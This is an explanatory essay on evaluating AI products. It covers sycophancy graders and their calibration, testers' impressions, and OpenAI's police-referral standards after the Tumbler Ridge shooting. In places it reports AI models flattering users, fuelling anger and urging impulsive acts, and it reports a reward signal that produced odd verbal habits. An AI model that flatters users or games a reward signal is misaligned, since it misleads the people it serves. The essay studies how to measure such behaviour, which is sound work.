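|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, to shorten waits | Slightly worse results, which the company considered an acceptable price |
| 26 March: a bug that kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning in some sessions | Nothing, despite code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
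| 16 April: an instruction to keep answers short | Nothing in several weeks of testing, though a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop |

In the first row, the evaluation detected the loss but the company misjudged how much users would mind, so this was not really a failure of measurement. The second row shows the risk of relying on staff to notice what tests miss. Two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment running only inside the company, hid the bug from most of the people looking for it. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use exactly the same version as the public. It also found that a newer Claude model could spot the bug when reviewing the code with enough context, while the previous model couldn't, so automated reviews may catch more of these faults in future.

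### How often the impressions are wrong

These stories became well known because people's impressions were right, so they are weak evidence that companies should trust impressions like these. If a tester says that a version feels off and it turns out to be fine, nobody writes a public report about it. OpenAI hasn't said how often its testers felt this way about earlier versions, or how many of the testers who tried HH had no objection.

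Investigating user complaints can give mixed results, as OpenAI found with Codex, its coding agent. In autumn 2025 more and more users complained that Codex was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how a team spent a week testing possible explanations. They found several small faults but no single large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Recent prompt changes hadn't made Codex worse, and response times had generally improved, although users said it had become slower.

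To find out how reliable testers' impressions are, a company would need to record all of them. Before seeing any test results, each tester would write down whether they would block the version, what seemed wrong and how confident they were. Someone who hadn't seen these answers would later judge whether the version had a serious fault.

Suppose 10 of 100 versions have a serious fault, and testers object to eight of those ten. If they also object to 27 of the 90 good versions, 23% of their objections are right. Acting on them is worthwhile if releasing a bad version is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as needlessly delaying a good one. But if they object to 72 of the 90 good versions, they object to 80% of both good and bad versions, so their objections contain no information about which versions are bad, even though the company would remember the same eight successes as in the first case.

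A record of launches alone would take years to become useful, because OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Blocked versions never reach the public, so their faults might never be discovered, just as nobody sees what a defendant kept in jail would have done on release. The company could get more data by having testers rate every candidate version without knowing which is which. It could include the current version and one that engineers had deliberately made flattering. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports a similar check on a questionnaire about chatbots. Chatbots set up to be sycophantic scored higher than those set up not to be.

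### Turning an impression into a measurement

A company can often turn an impression into something it can measure, instead of simply trusting or ignoring it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an unusually easy case. After the company released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in its answers asked colleagues investigating its verbal habits to count those words too. They found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175%.

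Counting also helped to find the cause. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which makes them about 78 times as common per response there as elsewhere. OpenAI then found that a reward signal for this personality tended to score answers higher when they mentioned such creatures. People still had to check how each word was used, because raccoons, trolls and pigeons were part of the same habit but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

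Flattery has no such list of words. "That's a great idea" may be flattery or simply true, and a response can encourage a reckless plan without a single compliment. Measuring it takes four steps:

1. Staff collect conversations, including ones that worried testers, ordinary ones and borderline cases.
2. Experts label each conversation as flattering or not, without seeing each other's answers.
3. Engineers write instructions for a grader, usually another language model, which gives each conversation a score for flattery.
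4. They compare the scores with the experts' labels and choose a threshold for flagging conversations.

This doesn't require an enormous number of labels. *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures several kinds of sycophancy, used 150 examples to check its grader, after a calculation suggested it needed at least 113. The engineers should also reserve some labels for a final check, because a grader can look good on the examples they used to adjust it. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives the same advice about choosing the threshold.

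### When the experts disagree

People often disagree about what counts as sycophancy. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) had three people label each of 300 responses, and pairs of labellers agreed 75% of the time on average. The automated grader agreed with the majority label 82% of the time. Matching one expert's labels 95% of the time is an unreasonable target for a grader when another expert can't reach it.

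Asking narrower questions can reveal where the disagreement comes from. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators judged 48 conversations. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.72 on whether the response had fallen below a proper standard, but only 0.46 on whether the user had given a cue for the model to go along with. If a company's experts showed this pattern, the company should clarify what counts as a cue before blaming the grader.

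*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that a grader can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question about a conversation correctly 93% of the time, each person does so 84% of the time, and their errors are independent. The model and a person then agree about 79% of the time, while two people agree only about 73% of the time, because people make more mistakes than the model.

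High agreement can hide a systematic mistake, though. The grader in *ELEPHANT* sometimes treated advice to "be empathetic" as emotional support just because it contained the word "empathetic", an error obvious to the human annotators. So people should read the conversations where they and the grader disagree, as well as count them.

### Criteria that change during grading

Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgements. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build software with language models use a tool called EvalGen to create automated graders. Most of them made graders for a program that picked out the names of well-known people and organisations from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the program's output, but grading it also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria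 drift".

Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted the ones they had. Two began by rejecting any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most of the entries were proper nouns. One participant admitted giving an answer a bad grade just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another wished the tool had forced everyone to look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

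The same thing could easily happen with flattery. Experts might start by looking for excessive praise, then see a response that contains none but tells an angry user to resign immediately. OpenAI's description of HH went beyond flattery to include fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. If the experts widen their definition after 100 conversations, their first 100 labels will follow a different rule from the rest. A grader that applies the final definition perfectly could then appear to make mistakes.

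The simplest remedy is to treat the first batch as practice. The experts label it, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definition, and label the batch again. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because people's criteria depend partly on the outputs they have seen. A new model may flatter in new ways, so each major update is a reason to revisit the definition.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) builds on this finding in a tool for assigning scores. It argues that, besides discovering criteria from examples, people need to compare examples with the same score and examples with different scores to work out which criteria separate them.

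Engineers then have to check that the grader follows the new definition. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of the criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The grader kept its original verdict for 83% of one model's responses and 68% of another's. A company could therefore improve its definition of flattery and find that the grader's verdicts hardly change.

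### Choosing the grader's threshold

Suppose experts labelled 200 conversations and found 40 of them flattering. Engineers try the grader with a strict threshold and a loose one.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering conversations flagged (of 40) | 30 | 38 |
| Flattering conversations missed | 10 | 2 |
| Other conversations flagged (of 160) | 16 | 48 |
| Agreement with the experts | 87% | 75% |
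| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0.45 |

Plain agreement with the experts is a poor guide because most of the conversations aren't flattering. A useless grader that never flagged anything would still agree with the experts on 80% of the conversations, more than the grader does at the loose threshold.

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

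κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With the strict threshold, the experts label 20% of the conversations flattering and the grader flags 23%. If their labels were unrelated, both would label a conversation flattering 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the time and not flattering 0.80 × 0.77 = 61.6% of the time, so they would agree on 66.2% by chance. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.662) / (1 − 0.662), or 0.62, compared with zero for the grader that never flags anything.

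*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) sets out a common convention, though not as a hard rule, under which a kappa of 0.62 is "substantial" agreement and 0.45 is only "moderate". An engineer who looked only at agreement and kappa would choose the strict threshold, even though it misses ten flattering conversations instead of two. Kappa doesn't account for whether a miss is worse than a false alarm, so it can't determine which threshold is better.

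Real graders involve the same choice. *PersistBench* (2026) checked its sycophancy grader on 50 labelled samples and found 78% agreement and a kappa of 0.54. The published rates imply that the grader missed 6 of 31 bad responses and wrongly flagged 5 of 19 acceptable ones. Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describe two graders for safety violations. The one that was right 90% of the time caught only 57% of the violations, while the one that was right 85% of the time caught 76%.

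Collot and colleagues recommend a measure called Youden's J, which is the share of real problems flagged minus the share of harmless cases flagged. Unlike kappa, it doesn't depend on how common the problem is in the sample. In the invented example, J is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65 for the strict threshold and 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65 for the loose one. Because the two thresholds tie, engineers have to consider what they want the grader for.

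The loose threshold finds eight more flattering conversations but raises 32 more false alarms. If staff will read the flagged conversations, that is worthwhile when a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm. But flattery may be much rarer in ordinary use than in the sample, which staff chose partly because it worried them. If only 2% of conversations are flattering, the loose threshold raises 49 more false alarms for each extra flattering conversation it finds.

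The strict threshold is slightly better when the grader is used to compare a new version with the old one before release. Suppose the old version flatters users in 5% of conversations and the new one in 15%. The share of conversations the grader flags rises from about 13% to 20% with the strict threshold and from about 33% to 40% with the loose one. Both increases are 6.5 percentage points, but the loose threshold's many false alarms add noise, so measuring the increase with the same precision takes about 1.7 times as many conversations.

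With 1,000 conversations from each version, an increase of that size would be hard to mistake for chance. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one. A good grader would probably have shown that HH was more flattering than GG. Somebody at OpenAI would still have had to decide how large an increase in flattery should block the release of a version that users preferred.

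## The ChatGPT account flagged before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI staff reportedly disagreed about whether to tell the police about a ChatGPT user whom the company's software had flagged for violent content. OpenAI banned the account but did not report the user. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then herself.

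### Facts, reports and allegations

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to law enforcement. The company banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning", which it required for a referral.

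On 10 February 2026 the user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at her former school. After police named her, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account and shared it with police.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the ban ten days after the shooting. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, the newspaper reported that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees discussed alerting Canadian police before deciding against it. Giansante writes in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* that some of them urged the company to make a report. OpenAI confirmed the ban to BetaKit but had not released the chat logs to the public or the Canadian government, so outsiders couldn't judge how clear the warning was.

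Seven families sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, and 30 people who were present at the shooting sued in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes their claims and the company's denials.

| | The lawsuits allege | OpenAI replies |
|---|---|---|
| How serious the chats looked | Investigators found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police | The chats did not meet its standard for a referral |
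| Who decided | The global affairs team under Chris Lehane overruled the investigators, and Altman approved | Lehane had no part in the decision, and the investigators don't report to him |
| Why | To protect the company's public image | Politics and public relations play no part in such decisions |

In one complaint, the plaintiffs make the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they believe it but don't know it first-hand. In the published denial, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, does not directly address whether investigators recommended a report.

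British Columbia's government filed its own suit on 21 September. The province also says that leaders overruled safety staff, but its suit cites whistleblowers who had spoken to the Wall Street Journal, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The suit therefore does not independently confirm the newspaper's reporting on this point. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

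### The score and the standard

Two thresholds determine whether OpenAI reports a user to the police. The first is the score at which software sends a conversation to a human reviewer, and the second is the standard of risk at which employees call the police.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides when to notify the police. Classifiers and other automated tools scan what users write and do for signs of violence. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context, including the user's behaviour over time, and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria. It notifies the police only after human review, if it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

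The software had already flagged the account and people had reviewed it, so a lower score threshold would not have changed the decision in June 2025. OpenAI said the chats were bad enough for a ban but did not meet the standard for calling the police.

OpenAI also missed Van Rootselaar's second account. It has a system for spotting banned users who come back, but it says it learned of this account only after the shooting. Better detection might have given reviewers another chance to recognise the danger. The case also shows a weakness of banning someone without telling anyone else, because Van Rootselaar could keep using ChatGPT through an account that OpenAI had not linked to her.

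### Target, means and timing

O'Leary writes that OpenAI loosened its standard for referrals "several months ago" with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to consider the risk imminent. Under the new criteria, she says, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

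There are good reasons for the change. Someone planning an attack may ask a chatbot about one part of it and work out the rest elsewhere. A person who already has a gun doesn't need to ask how to get one, and may not have chosen a date. In June 2025 the Tumbler Ridge attack was eight months away, so even a user who had named the date might not have seemed an imminent danger. A novelist might describe all three in detail and intend no harm.

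Suppose, for illustration, that each would-be attacker has a 50% chance of mentioning the target, the means and the timing, each independently of the others. A standard that required all three would miss seven attackers in eight. Requiring only one would catch seven in eight, but it would also flag a huge number of harmless people, including anyone who asks about guns for a school essay. Reviewers therefore need to use judgement instead of a checklist, which makes it harder to tell whether they treat similar cases alike.

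Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the change took effect. A date "several months" before O'Leary's letter would fall before the shooting. In that case, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently banned for violence, but the letter does not mention any such check.

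A company can also easily say after a shooting that it would now report the shooter. OpenAI could test this claim by removing the names from the shooter's June 2025 chats, mixing them with chats from other users banned for violence, and having reviewers who don't know what happened next apply the new standard to them all. If the reviewers chose to report most of the accounts, the new standard would include the shooter's only because it leads to reports on most users banned for violence.

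OpenAI committed to "periodically assessing" the thresholds its automated systems use to detect potential violence, but it did not commit to lowering or publishing them.

### A rare intent among hundreds of millions of users

O'Leary says hundreds of millions of people use OpenAI's products. With so many users, even an excellent classifier would raise far more false alarms than correct ones. All figures in the following example are invented.

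Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and in one quarter 500 of them seriously intend to kill somebody and show some sign of it in their chats. The software flags 90% of these people and 0.1% of everyone else. That is 450 would-be attackers and about 500,000 harmless users, so about one in 1,100 flagged users intends to kill. At five minutes per flag, reviewing them all would take about 80 people working full-time for the quarter.

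The next table compares reviewers who apply different standards for calling the police. Under the bell-curve assumptions from the first section, the reviewers in all three rows are about equally good at telling dangerous users from harmless ones.

| Standard for a referral | Flagged attackers reported | Flagged harmless users reported | Attackers reported | Harmless people reported | Positive predictive value |
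|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 0.01% | 135 | 50 | 73% |
| Medium | 54% | 0.1% | 243 | 500 | 33% |
| Loose | 80% | 1% | 360 | 5,000 | 7% |

For each extra attacker reported, moving from the strict standard to the medium one adds about four wrong reports, and moving from medium to loose adds about 38.

The company could lower the software's threshold instead. Suppose it then flagged 96% of would-be attackers and 0.5% of everyone else. Reviewers would have to read about 2.5 million flags, five times as many as before. Under the medium standard, they would report 16 more attackers and 2,000 more harmless people, or about 120 wrong reports for each extra attacker. Even that ratio assumes they would read the last chat as carefully as the first, and the sepsis alerts and coding prompts in earlier sections give little reason to expect that.

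The cost rule from the first section can help to choose a standard, but a report to the police doesn't always prevent an attack. Let p be the probability that the user will attack, C the harm done by a wrong report, H the harm done by an attack, and q the probability that a report prevents it. Reporting causes an expected harm of (1 − p) × C and prevents an expected harm of p × q × H, so it is worthwhile when

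p > C / (C + q × H)

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrong report and police can prevent one attack in ten, the company should report anyone whose probability of attacking is above about 1%. About 2.5% of the extra people reported under the loose standard are would-be attackers, so even that standard would be justified. If police can prevent only one attack in 100, the threshold rises to about 9%, and the medium standard is better. A sensible reporting standard therefore depends partly on what police do with the reports, which an AI company can't control and may not know.

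The formula counts only the harm to people who are wrongly reported. It leaves out the effect on everyone else who knows the company reads flagged chats, such as a teenager who decides not to tell anyone about his violent thoughts.

### Judging the 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or just over two a day. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company published no figure for any earlier quarter. The company also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many led to arrests, or how many users or conversations they came from.

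OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and links to news reports about two cases. In one, police in Brazil arrested a farmer and accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which sent it on to Brazil. A court case may establish what the man intended. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

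The dates Rijo gives also suggest that this was not one of the 200 referrals. The man left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so police must have arrested him around 20 June, before the third quarter began.

A total of 200 police referrals could be very good or very bad. If 150 of those people were planning attacks, OpenAI may have saved many lives, and might save more by loosening its standard further. If five were, police investigated 195 people who weren't planning attacks. Outcomes alone can't show which is closer to the truth, because when no attack follows a police visit, the visit may have prevented one or the person may never have planned one.

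To judge the process, outsiders would need to know how many conversations the software flagged, how many of them human reviewers read, and how many referrals police found to be groundless. They would also need to know how often users whom reviewers had cleared, or banned without a referral to police, went on to attack somebody. As with the testers who doubted GPT-4o, nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the employees who reportedly urged the company to alert police in June 2025 had been wrong about other users.

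OpenAI does publish exact figures on child exploitation, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. Those cases are usually easier to judge, because an image of child abuse is illegal whatever its owner plans to do next. The company has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to including the number of referrals by country or the number of bans.

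### The case for a duty to report

Canadian privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants a mandatory national minimum standard for all AI companies. He told reporters that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing a threat. According to the news site paNOW, he also argued that a clear legal standard would protect companies from privacy complaints, since they would be following the law.

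Giansante compares AI companies with banks, which must report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing, even if they think reporting is bad for business. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people checking these safety systems are those who profit from them.

The system for bank reports could also be a model for limiting the harm of false alarms. Canadian banks send their reports to a financial intelligence agency, FINTRAC, which analyses them and passes some on to the police. An equivalent agency for chatbots could receive many doubtful cases without the police visiting every user. Giansante reports that Altman and the AI minister discussed a similar idea, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations before anyone notified the police. But users would still have to accept that people outside the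 company might read their chats.

### The case against it

Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks a lower mandatory standard would be a mistake. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that it would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose harmless people to police investigations "or worse". He also doubts that such a rule would be limited to chatbots. He told BetaKit that people wouldn't want Google to monitor their emails and report them, and he sees no significant difference between that and doing the same with chatbots.

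Geist says that, with hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban. But he would judge OpenAI by whether its process was reasonable and whether it followed that process. That test is fair to the reviewers, who had to decide without knowing the outcome, but it is little comfort to the families. Outsiders also can't apply it without seeing the criteria and the chats.

Police may not be the best people to receive these reports either. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that officers lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell chatbots, including messages from users with mental health problems. OpenAI has warned that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. The Canadian civil-liberties group JCCF (2026) argues that the political responses to Tumbler Ridge may violate the right to protection from unreasonable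 search.

Geist and Eby both want the standard to be public and uniform, and they disagree mainly about how low it should be. The right level depends heavily on how many wrong reports each possible standard would produce, and OpenAI hasn't released that information. Geist would also require companies to publish annual totals of their disclosures to the police. Publishing those totals first, along with what police found, would give lawmakers a much better basis for setting a legal minimum.

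### The therapist's duty to warn

Some jurisdictions already require therapists to act when a patient threatens somebody. The best-known case began in 1969, when a student told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her family, and he killed her about two months later.

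In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court ruled that therapists who conclude, or should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this might mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. Other American states have different rules, and some allow therapists to warn without requiring it.

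Canada's Supreme Court considered when a psychiatrist may break confidentiality in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). It considered whether there was a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the danger was of death or serious injury, and whether it was imminent. The court said that an imminent danger must create a sense of urgency, but that the urgency could relate to a future time. On that reading, an attack eight months away would not automatically fail the test, but an unspecified school or town might make it harder to show that the group at risk was identifiable.

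A therapist can judge a threat better than someone reviewing chats, because the therapist has professional training, knows the patient's history, and can ask whether he owns a gun or has chosen a day. OpenAI's reviewers read what a stranger typed, which may be fiction or a joke. A therapist also sees dozens of patients, who have chosen to confide in a professional, while OpenAI's software searches the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. A duty written for therapists would therefore produce far more false alarms if lawmakers copied it for chatbots.

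Under both duties, patients who fear a report may stop talking about their violent thoughts, and then nobody has a chance to help. A report to the police may also fail to prevent a killing, as the psychologist's did in the Tarasoff case.

### Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. If a user expresses an intention to commit an act that could kill or seriously injure someone, the bill would require the chatbot to immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can reach a human being (Sookman, 2026, *Canada's Bill C-34*). Companies that break the law could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of their global revenue, whichever is greater.

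The duties Sookman lists do not include telling the police. To Do Canada's *What Bill C-34 could mean for children under 16 on social media* says chatbot services would have to be transparent about their thresholds for reporting crises, which is close to what Geist proposed. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026).

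Interrupting a chat makes sense at a much lower threshold than calling the police, because a false alarm only briefly annoys the user. OpenAI is introducing similar measures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will be able to end conversations in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such conversations. Since July, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert if the company deactivates their teenager's account over violence. These steps might discourage some people or bring help sooner, but a determined attacker could ignore a helpline number, just as Van Rootselaar got around a ban.

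Critics expect the bill to increase surveillance even without a duty to report. An Epoch Times article about the chatbot rules argues that unclear duties and large penalties would give companies a reason to monitor users more closely. Much of the law's effect will depend on later rules. In *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026), Geist told a parliamentary committee that he had counted 50 key decisions the bill leaves to the cabinet or to a regulator that doesn't exist yet. By 5 December the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

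### The lawsuits in California

The families' lawsuits could influence companies sooner than the bill. Their lawyers argue that OpenAI was negligent because it knew of the danger and did not tell the police. British Columbia is asking for damages and a court order that would change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Eby blames the later lawsuits on OpenAI, which he says walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

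In September OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company cited witnesses and records there, as well as local questions about policing, mental health treatment and gun regulation. Those questions bear on whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. If the cases go to trial, the lawyers may obtain the chats and the staff's messages about them, which would show how strong the warning was and who decided not to pass it on.
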